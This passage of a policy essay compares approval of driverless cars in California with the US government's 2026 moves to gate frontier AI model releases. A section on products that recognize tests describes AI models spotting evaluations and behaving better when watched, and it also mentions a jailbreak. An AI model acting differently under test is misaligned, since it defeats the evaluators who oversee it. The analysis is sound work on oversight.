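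The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate how a thicker part will change the load a wing can bear, whereas a model's developer usually has to train the model to find out how a change in training will alter its behaviour. A safety case that covered a model's whole life would therefore still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects for a different reason. He thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that a bad one is "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. That danger seems especially large for models, because the company that wants to release the model writes the case and officials have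 no definite standard for rejecting it.

### Products that recognize a test

A safety case can also rest on tests that a product passes by behaving differently than it does in normal use. In the United States, a car's emissions need federal certification before sale, although its crash safety doesn't. Volkswagen got this certification for diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 by deliberately installing software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. The software relied partly on the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

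Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A physical product with an exact pass mark can also be built to defeat a test, and prior approval failed to prevent this for years. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that defeated the test, so a regulator could in principle have found it by examining the code. A model, however, can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and examiners can't read its billions of parameters as they would read an ordinary program.

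There is some evidence that recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model's replies to testers sometimes described the exchange as a likely test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The newer Claude models that attacked less in the UK AI Security Institute's replay also more often produced text identifying it as a test.

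Testing can be unreliable even if a model can tell that it is being tested only some of the time. If a model would misbehave in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those, examiners would see misbehaviour in only 1 of every 10,000 tests. With 3,000 tests, they would have a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 5% if the model recognized none of the tests. They would need 30,000 tests to bring that chance back down to 5%. If the model recognized every test and behaved well in all of them, no number of tests would reveal the misbehaviour.

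Examiners can copy the West Virginia researchers by making tests more like real use, for instance by building them from tasks that people have given a model. But the most realistic tests can be dangerous, as the institute found with Claude Mythos 5. Watching a model in ordinary use avoids the problem of the model recognizing a test, but it happens too late to inform approval before release.

### Changes after the test

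People may also use a model in a form that nobody tested. Other companies can connect it to a web browser, give it memory or write software that checks its work. Months after release, users can discover prompts that get around its safeguards.

These additions can make a large difference without changing the model. If a hacking task has ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 11% of the time. A program that lets it retry each failed step once would raise its success rate to 96% per step and about 66% overall.

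Testers can partly allow for future improvements in a model's tools by giving it the best tools they have and assuming that someone will build better ones. They can't know how much better those will be, because they may have only weeks to experiment, while attackers have as long as they like.

Robotaxi companies have more control over what people add to their cars. California also requires a modified permit for seven kinds of change. According to Covington, these range from a different level of automation to different days of operation, and a modification requires more test miles.

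New software is harder to deal with. The California DMV proposed that companies send it a revised safety case within 10 business days of a material change. It dropped the idea after commenters said it was unclear which changes would count and that reporting all of them would be a burden. Strictly speaking, a substantial update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero, because those miles were driven with different software. Officials who keep counting them are assuming that the update made nothing worse.

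Developers of general-purpose models can rerun automated tests on every new version. An agency could let them release updates that pass, much as the FDA does for medical devices under a change control plan. But these tests show only whether an update has made a known problem worse, and won't reveal a new ability that nobody has written a test for.

### Measuring one dangerous ability at a time

Examiners can measure some dangerous abilities even if they can't establish that a model is safe in general. Hacking skill is probably the easiest to measure. Examiners can hide a file on an isolated network with known weaknesses and ask the model to retrieve it. The model either succeeds or fails, and human experts can attempt the same task for comparison. Like a test of a car, this test has definite conditions, a baseline and an outcome to count.

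A success on such a test is stronger evidence than a failure. Breaking into the network once shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 tests about 61% of the time, yet a criminal who used it against 100 similar targets would have a 63% chance of breaking into at least one.

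Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder, because nobody can responsibly ask it to help make a real pathogen. Testers use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, which give less certain results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against such weapons. The company had not established that the model needed them, but its tests could no longer rule this out.

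Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. A model from before 2020 scored 32%, when guessing would give 25%. By 2024 the best model scored 90%, about the same as human experts. An exam can't show which leading model is more capable once they all get nearly full marks. Developers may also train their models on published questions, by accident or on purpose. Keeping the questions secret, as the US government does with its classified cyber benchmark, makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test's quality.

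Tests of particular abilities could support a limited form of approval. An agency could set a threshold for skill in hacking or biology and block the release of any model above it until the developer showed that its safeguards worked. The agency couldn't choose that threshold from test scores alone, because the skill that lets a criminal break into a hospital's network also lets the hospital find and fix the weakness first.

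## What California's driverless permits have achieved

California has required permits for automated vehicles since 2014, long before anyone could reliably judge how safely software drives. Its record is therefore useful evidence of what a permit system can do when tests before launch reveal little.

### The stages of approval

The state legislature legalized testing of self-driving cars in 2012. Rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and rules for cars without one followed in April 2018. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage. A company that wants to carry passengers needs a matching permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and limousine services. The table is based on the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

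| DMV permit | Who is in the car | What the matching CPUC permit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | Free rides |
| Driverless testing | Nobody, but remote staff stay in contact | Free rides |
| Deployment | A safety driver or nobody, depending on the service | Paid rides |

For both kinds of driverless service, the company must also give the CPUC a plan for protecting its passengers.

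The 2018 rules relied heavily on companies' own assurances. To get a deployment permit, a company certified that its cars could obey traffic law, described the conditions they could handle, and gave the police a plan for dealing with the cars. Companies testing without a driver had to monitor the cars continuously and train their remote operators, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. The DMV could ask for more documents, but it did not require a safety case or a minimum mileage.

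Few companies have advanced beyond testing with a driver. As of June 2026, 36 companies held a permit for that stage, down from a peak of 58, according to the California Assembly. Six had ever received a permit for driverless testing, and three for driverless deployment. The numbers may be low because officials were strict, or because companies ran out of money or never built a car that could drive itself.

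### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous under California law because they needed constant human supervision. According to WattEV2Buy's *DMV California list of permits for testing autonomous vehicles*, the DMV offered to help Uber get a permit, but the two couldn't agree on how to classify the technology. After a week the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona.

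Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. Under a 2015 executive order, someone inside or outside the car had to be able to direct its movement if necessary, but Uber didn't have to apply for permission to test.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but doesn't regulate vehicles, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

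By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, it could no longer brake hard enough to avoid it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking and reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

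The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the operator's distraction but listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that Arizona require companies to describe in an application how they would keep their operators attentive, and that experts review the application before the state grants a permit.

It isn't clear that California's permit would have prevented the crash. California required a trained operator who actively monitored the car, and the NTSB found that Uber's operator was trained and understood the system. California, which had forced Uber out, also gave it a testing permit in March 2017, a year before the crash.

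California officials would at least have known more about Uber's earlier crashes. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the company's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the death. Most were minor, but in one a car drove into a post in a bicycle lane. Arizona officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies. California required companies to report crashes, but its officials might not have seen a pattern, since most of Uber's were minor.

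Pennsylvania's response was closer to what might have helped. Uber also tested in Pittsburgh, and after the Tempe crash the state asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied. Officials asked each for more documents or explanations before granting a permit. This is some evidence that reviewers find gaps in applications, although the NTSB didn't report whether any were dangerous.

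### Pony.ai's rounding error

In October 2021 a driverless test car from the start-up Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. Small rounding errors in the software had caused a diagnostic check to falsely report that the car's estimate of its location was wrong. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

The DMV quickly suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit. By late 2022, the DMV had let the company test again, but only with a safety driver. It also took action over the safety records of Pony.ai's test drivers, and the company later moved its operations out of California.

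An examiner was unlikely to find this fault in advance, because only a rare combination of tiny errors caused it. The permit was useful afterwards, when it let the DMV stop the driverless tests without first proving a defect, even though nobody had been hurt. The federal recall of three cars came the following March, after Pony.ai had fixed the code.

### What Cruise showed officials

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got the CPUC's first driverless deployment permit in June 2022. That December, Cruise and Waymo both asked to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

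In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request, citing emergency calls about automated cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, some for minutes and others for hours. The city wanted the companies to meet safety requirements before they expanded, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The CPUC approved Waymo's and Cruise's requests on 10 August by three votes to one.

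Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, which would have taken all of the company's driverless cars off the road. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another driver knocked her into its path. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and reached 7 mph.

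Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended with the car's first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

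The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits mainly because it had decided that the cars weren't safe to operate on public roads and had found that Cruise misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but it had to stop running cars without a driver in the meantime. It kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Cruise said at the time that it had shown the DMV the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had meant to play all of it but had internet trouble, and that they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Even by this account, officials had to rely on Cruise's video and on its employees' willingness to explain what the officials couldn't see.

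In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report to federal investigators. These fines, about $2.1 million in total, were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit mattered far more. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension and never regained its California permits. General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

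Refusing the August expansion might have prevented the injury if it had led Cruise to run fewer cars. But Cruise could still have run test cars and given free rides under its other permits, and complaints about blocked streets gave little warning that a car would drag someone. The approval process more clearly failed to deal with the blocked streets, because the city had described that problem seven months before the vote.

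### What the April 2026 rules changed

The DMV rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 state law on how automated cars deal with emergency crews. Most of the changes address weaknesses that had already appeared.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Companies mostly vouched for their own cars | The DMV reviews a safety case |
| Companies didn't have to go through the stages in order | Minimum miles at each testing stage |
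| The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit | It can limit the fleet, area, hours, roads or weather, or require a safety driver |
| Disengagement reports could mislead | Reports of stalls, hard braking and system failures |
| Police couldn't ticket a car with no driver | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance |
| Cars got in the way of emergency crews | Staff must answer calls within 30 seconds, and cars must leave a closed area on request |
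| Cars might not cope with new conditions | Seven kinds of change need new permission |

The restrictions are the most direct response to Cruise. The DMV can now order the kind of fleet cut it had to negotiate in 2023. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that it has dealt with the problem.

The change in reporting is also an improvement. A disengagement happens when the automated system hands over control or a test driver takes it. Companies had to report these events every year, and people often treated a low number as a sign of a safe car. Suppose one company's software hands over control ten times in 1,000 miles, each time because its confidence is low, while another's keeps driving in all but one of the same situations. The second company looks ten times better, but its cars may be more dangerous. The NTSB cited this criticism in 2019, seven years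 before the DMV dropped the reports.

The new measures are harder to improve by taking risks. A company could still reduce hard braking by making its cars slower to react, but it would then tend to report more crashes. The new rules also require reports from commercial fleets. The old rules required crash and disengagement reports only for cars under a testing permit, so the DMV could require less information after a service opened to the public, when there were many more cars on the road.

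The requirement for new permission matters most when a company moves into harder conditions. Waymo already needed the DMV's agreement before it entered new areas. Covington points out that under the new rules, a company may also have to add to its safety case before such a change, so it may have to plan months ahead. The permission requirement would not have caught Pony.ai's rounding error unless the faulty code had been introduced with one of the seven changes.

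### The December 2025 blackout

San Francisco had a large power cut on 20 December 2025, while the DMV was still revising its rules. Traffic signals went out, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

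Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles in California before the power cut, but mostly with working traffic lights. A good crash rate on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the cars will handle a city-wide failure that affects all of them at once. A safety case should provide better evidence, because a power cut is easy to foresee. An examiner could ask what the whole fleet would do if the traffic lights failed, and how many staff would be available to help.

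The 30-second rule for emergency calls, which took effect on 1 July 2026, directly addresses delays like the 53-minute hold. The new stall reports may be less helpful, because a stop counts as a stall only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips after the blackout, according to the California Assembly, so the company might not have had to report many of the 1,593 stops.

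The police notices have a similar weakness. A company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car was a clear danger. But the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may not find out if a company fails to pass one on. The rules also set no penalty for receiving a notice, although a series of notices could give the DMV a reason to restrict a fleet.

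### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict part of a service when it barred Waymo from every freeway in California. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the ban took effect on 11 November after two incidents near San Francisco. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

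Waymo said the construction incident involved no injuries or collisions. The company kept its permit and could still carry passengers on other roads. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

This is probably the best example of what the new rules can do. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to suspend a service that gave more than a million rides a month, persuade Waymo to leave the freeways, or do nothing. Suspending the whole service could have made the roads more dangerous, because Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do.

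Acting before an injury can also matter a great deal. Suppose one in 50 trips into a construction zone injures a worker. If officials step in after five such trips instead of waiting for an injury, they have about a 90% chance of acting before anyone gets hurt.

But the approval process had not kept cars with this fault off public roads. Earlier in the year, Waymo had stopped its freeway service for six weeks to work on how its cars handled construction zones. The DMV said the problem recurred despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions.

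### Arizona and Texas

Arizona's rules have remained much lighter. Since March 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside has had to send the state a written statement that the cars meet federal standards, can bring themselves to a safe stop and have the required registration and insurance. At first, the company could send this statement up to 60 days after it began testing. The state had no process for verifying it. Arizona put similar requirements into statute in 2021.

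In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles and allowed companies to operate without a state permit. A law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorization, but the requirement took effect only on 28 May 2026. Most of Waymo's record in Austin therefore comes from a period when no state official had approved the service.

Arizona also stopped a fleet without a permit system. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe death, while California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise. However, Uber's car had killed someone and police had the video, whereas Cruise left officials with incomplete information. California's advantage is that it can act on less serious evidence, as it did with Pony.ai and Waymo's freeway service. Texas's new powers may work more slowly, because the state must first give the company time to correct the problem.

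Waymo's crash rates by city can't show conclusively whether California's approach is safer. The available figures for Phoenix and San Francisco conflict, and the comparison would be hard to interpret even if they didn't, because the cities' streets, traffic and human drivers differ.

A bigger problem is that California's oversight may also have changed Waymo's cars in other states, because they run similar software. Cruise stopped its cars in Arizona and Texas after California suspended it, and Waymo restricted its freeway service in other markets while it evaluated the November incidents. Waymo's crash rates would be similar in every state whether California's oversight made its cars safer everywhere or had no effect.

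Comparing companies instead of cities would be more informative if every company published its mileage. Researchers would still have to account for the possibility that more careful companies are more willing to apply in California.

### Tesla's service with a person in the seat

California's driverless rules don't apply to cars whose human drivers use driver-assistance software. In July 2025 Tesla launched what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) describes it as a chauffeur service in which human drivers use Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software.

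Tesla runs its ride service under a charter-party permit, which the California Public Utilities Commission also gives to limousine and charter bus companies. This permit doesn't allow rides in an autonomous vehicle, with or without someone behind the wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). It is a first step towards the permits that allow such rides.

In February 2026 Tesla held only the DMV's entry-level permit, for testing with a driver. In December it still didn't appear among the companies with CPUC permits for automated vehicles, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance. The source is weak, but it fits other reports from earlier in the year. The article adds that Tesla had been allowed to serve San José's airport since October 2025 because airport restrictions on driverless cars didn't apply to it.

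Tesla has reported no autonomous test miles in California for six years in a row, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, said Tesla was implying that regulators were holding it back, but that "regulators are ready, and they [Tesla] are not".

The required mileage is unlikely to be what stops Tesla. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile stage in 50 days, although they would have to do so under a testing permit, so miles that customers drive with driver assistance don't count. Tesla would also have to submit a safety case and report how its cars performed, which it may be unwilling or not ready to do.

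Uber made a similar argument in 2016, saying that cars needing supervision weren't autonomous. The DMV rejected it because Uber was developing a driverless system and using human operators to test it. Tesla also intends to remove the driver eventually, but it sells its current software to the public as driver assistance. The legal difference depends largely on what the company says its product is for, as with medical software.

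This distinction can leave a danger outside the driverless rules. A person who watches software drive well for hours may stop paying attention, as happened in Tempe. Tesla's drivers may pay closer attention than Uber's operator did, but Tesla doesn't need to make a safety case for relying on them.

The DMV does have some power over how Tesla describes its cars. In December 2025 it found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). Tesla avoided a suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing and making clear that "Full Self-Driving" needs supervision (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). The case was about whether buyers would understand what the software could do, and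 it did not settle how safely the software drives.

### Federal laws that could override state permits

Congress has come close before to limiting permits like California's. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. States would have kept control of matters such as registration, insurance and traffic law. The Senate never voted on the bill.

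A driverless permit would have been hard to place on either side of that line. A state could argue that it was licensing a driver, which is traditionally its job. But the DMV's review of a safety case looks a lot like regulating performance, and a federal court might well have agreed if a company had made that argument. The police notices would probably have survived because they enforce traffic law, and the CPUC's permits might have survived because they regulate a passenger service.

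The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced in the House in February, would set a similar limit on state rules and require makers to prepare a safety case. Federal requirements would spare companies from satisfying each state separately. They would do what California's permits do only if a federal official reviewed the safety case before launch and could stop a fleet quickly. A law that overrode the state permits without giving NHTSA similar powers would leave a gap in oversight, because the agency still has no standard for how safely software drives.

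Covington thinks federal law might already override California's requirements for a two-way voice link and for a light or other visual signal that the automated system is on, because these concern the design of the vehicle.

### Whether the permits prevented harm

The California Public Utilities Commission's list of requests for driverless deployment offers little evidence that officials often kept unsafe cars off the road by refusing permission. It shows six requests between November 2021 and January 2026, two from Cruise and four from Waymo. The commission approved all six, the last in August 2026. It put Cruise's approved expansion on hold only after the DMV had suspended the company.

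The DMV's record is harder to judge because its published list of permit holders doesn't show whether it turned other companies away or persuaded them to withdraw. The Assembly's review in June 2026 found only two enforcement actions, against Pony.ai and Cruise, and mentioned no refusals.

Nevada provides a much clearer example of a regulator limiting a service before it starts. Tesla asked to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, and in August 2026 the state allowed ten (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). It also limited the cars to 45 mph and banned airport pickups. If Tesla's cars crashed five times as often as human drivers and each drove 40,000 miles a year, ten cars would have about eight police-reportable crashes a year, and 5,000 would have about 4,000. A small first permit lets officials learn from real driving while limiting the damage if they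 have misjudged the cars' safety.

A permit requirement can also have an effect without any refusals, because some companies won't apply until they are ready. The best evidence is Tesla, which has carried passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat since June 2025 but still uses human drivers in California. The permit requirement is very likely the reason. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this has prevented injuries, because that depends on how Tesla's software would have driven without the human drivers.

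California's permits seem to have done more to stop problems from continuing than to prevent them. They let the DMV halt Pony.ai and restrict Waymo before anyone was hurt, and shut down a company it no longer trusted. There is much less evidence that officials found a dangerous fault by reading an application. The safety cases required since April 2026 might change that, but it is too early to tell.

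Even the power to stop a fleet depends on officials finding out what happened. The DMV had to learn from another agency that Cruise's car had dragged someone, and from social media and news reports that driverless cars were blocking streets. Under the new rules, companies still write the safety cases, count how often their cars stall and pass the police notices on to the DMV. Requiring the police to send their notices straight to the DMV would be a simple way to give it at least one source of information that the companies don't control.

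## How the United States began to approve model releases in 2026

California's DMV restricts driverless fleets under powers granted by state law. In June 2026 the federal government forced two AI models off the market, although no statute clearly gave it power over model releases. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its own new model at the government's request.

### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

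In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the company at first considered it too dangerous to release to the public and gave access to only a handful of partners.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed that the White House was studying an order that would let it block models it thought unsafe, according to the Miami Herald. Some officials publicly described the plan as an "FDA for AI". But the order drafted in May proposed only a voluntary scheme, in which the government would have up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it more widely. The version the president signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

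That version is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It mainly concerns hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it.

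The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to one of these models for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order says explicitly that it does not create any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

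Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two newest models. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model itself, according to Lawfare.

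On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The Commerce Department meanwhile authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's two models returned to the public on 1 July. A week later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

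On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished its voluntary framework but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

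### Why critics call this licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together amount to one. In his account, the government decides what requirements a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Companies agree because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

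The administration says the scheme is voluntary and involves no approval. As the order is worded, a developer can decline to share its model, or share it and then release it regardless of what officials find. The June controls were a separate response to a specific danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused.

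A threat that officials rarely carry out can still make a voluntary request hard to refuse. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $20 million and a forced shutdown after release would cost $200 million. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a shutdown. After 12 June, a developer with a model as capable as Fable could reasonably have put the chance above 10%.

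Conner's description therefore seems right for the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave up a planned launch and waited for permission. There is less evidence that it fits later releases, because a company can wait for officials without announcing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Developers are less likely to refuse under the threat of export controls, though that threat also makes the scheme less voluntary.

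Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to giving one president secret control, which could let officials favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models without restrictions. A judge in one of those cases called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless (WNYC, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but an appeals court upheld a parallel measure in September. These disputes don't prove that the June letter was a punishment, but the government has no good way to show otherwise when its procedure is secret.

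### Whether any statute allows it

The government can request voluntary cooperation with little legal authority, but it needs a statute to require a permit. The June order doesn't rely on any particular statute. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme with no plausible statutory basis.

In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, because of the risk that foreign military intelligence will use them. Commerce has often sent private letters of this general kind to stop chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's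 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The regulation on military intelligence fits the letter badly. It concerns users from only certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter also covered Canadians and Danes. Commerce also didn't explain what military-intelligence use it feared, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

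A bigger difficulty is that using a model may not be an export. Export law covers releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. But when a French engineer in Boston asks Fable a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the engineer receives only the answer. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release.

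Commerce could reply that a model's answers can give the model away, because a rival can ask it a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. The Harvard essay makes the good point that engineers can also work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to something like its source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

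The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's authority was at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. This theory would support controls on dangerous answers, but to cut off every foreign user, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to block those answers. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

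Other statutes don't fit much better. The main law on emergency economic powers excludes "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but that law mostly concerns securing supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think using it to restrict releases would be too risky in court.

Even a statute with roughly suitable wording might not be enough. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to move electricity production from coal to cleaner sources under a law that let it choose the "best system of emission reduction". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorize the agency to restructure the energy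 market. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a general approval system for AI, and they conclude that Congress would have to create such a system. They seem right about a permanent system. It is less clear that the doctrine would apply to a temporary order about two models, because such an order affects much less of the economy and judges often defer more to the executive on national security.

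No court has decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June. It argued that the directive went beyond any statute that could conceivably support it, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Another case could easily end without a ruling, since a 19-day hold will usually be over before a court can rule on it.

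### Whether holding back a model restrains speech

Congress could solve the problem of authority by passing a law, but the law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, an outright ban on publication requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A licensing system can survive with less proof if it has procedural safeguards.

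The main safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a U.S. Supreme Court case about film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without doing so, and a court convicted him, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. The board had no deadline for its decisions. If it refused a film, the cinema had to go to court and couldn't show the film in the meantime. In one earlier case, the first court ruling had taken four months and the successful appeal six.

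The Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction and held that the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or ask a court to stop the showing, and the court must decide promptly. Other cases require officials to follow clear standards, so that they can't refuse speech just because they dislike it.

Whether these rules apply to AI models is unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model. They doubt that it protects a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read.

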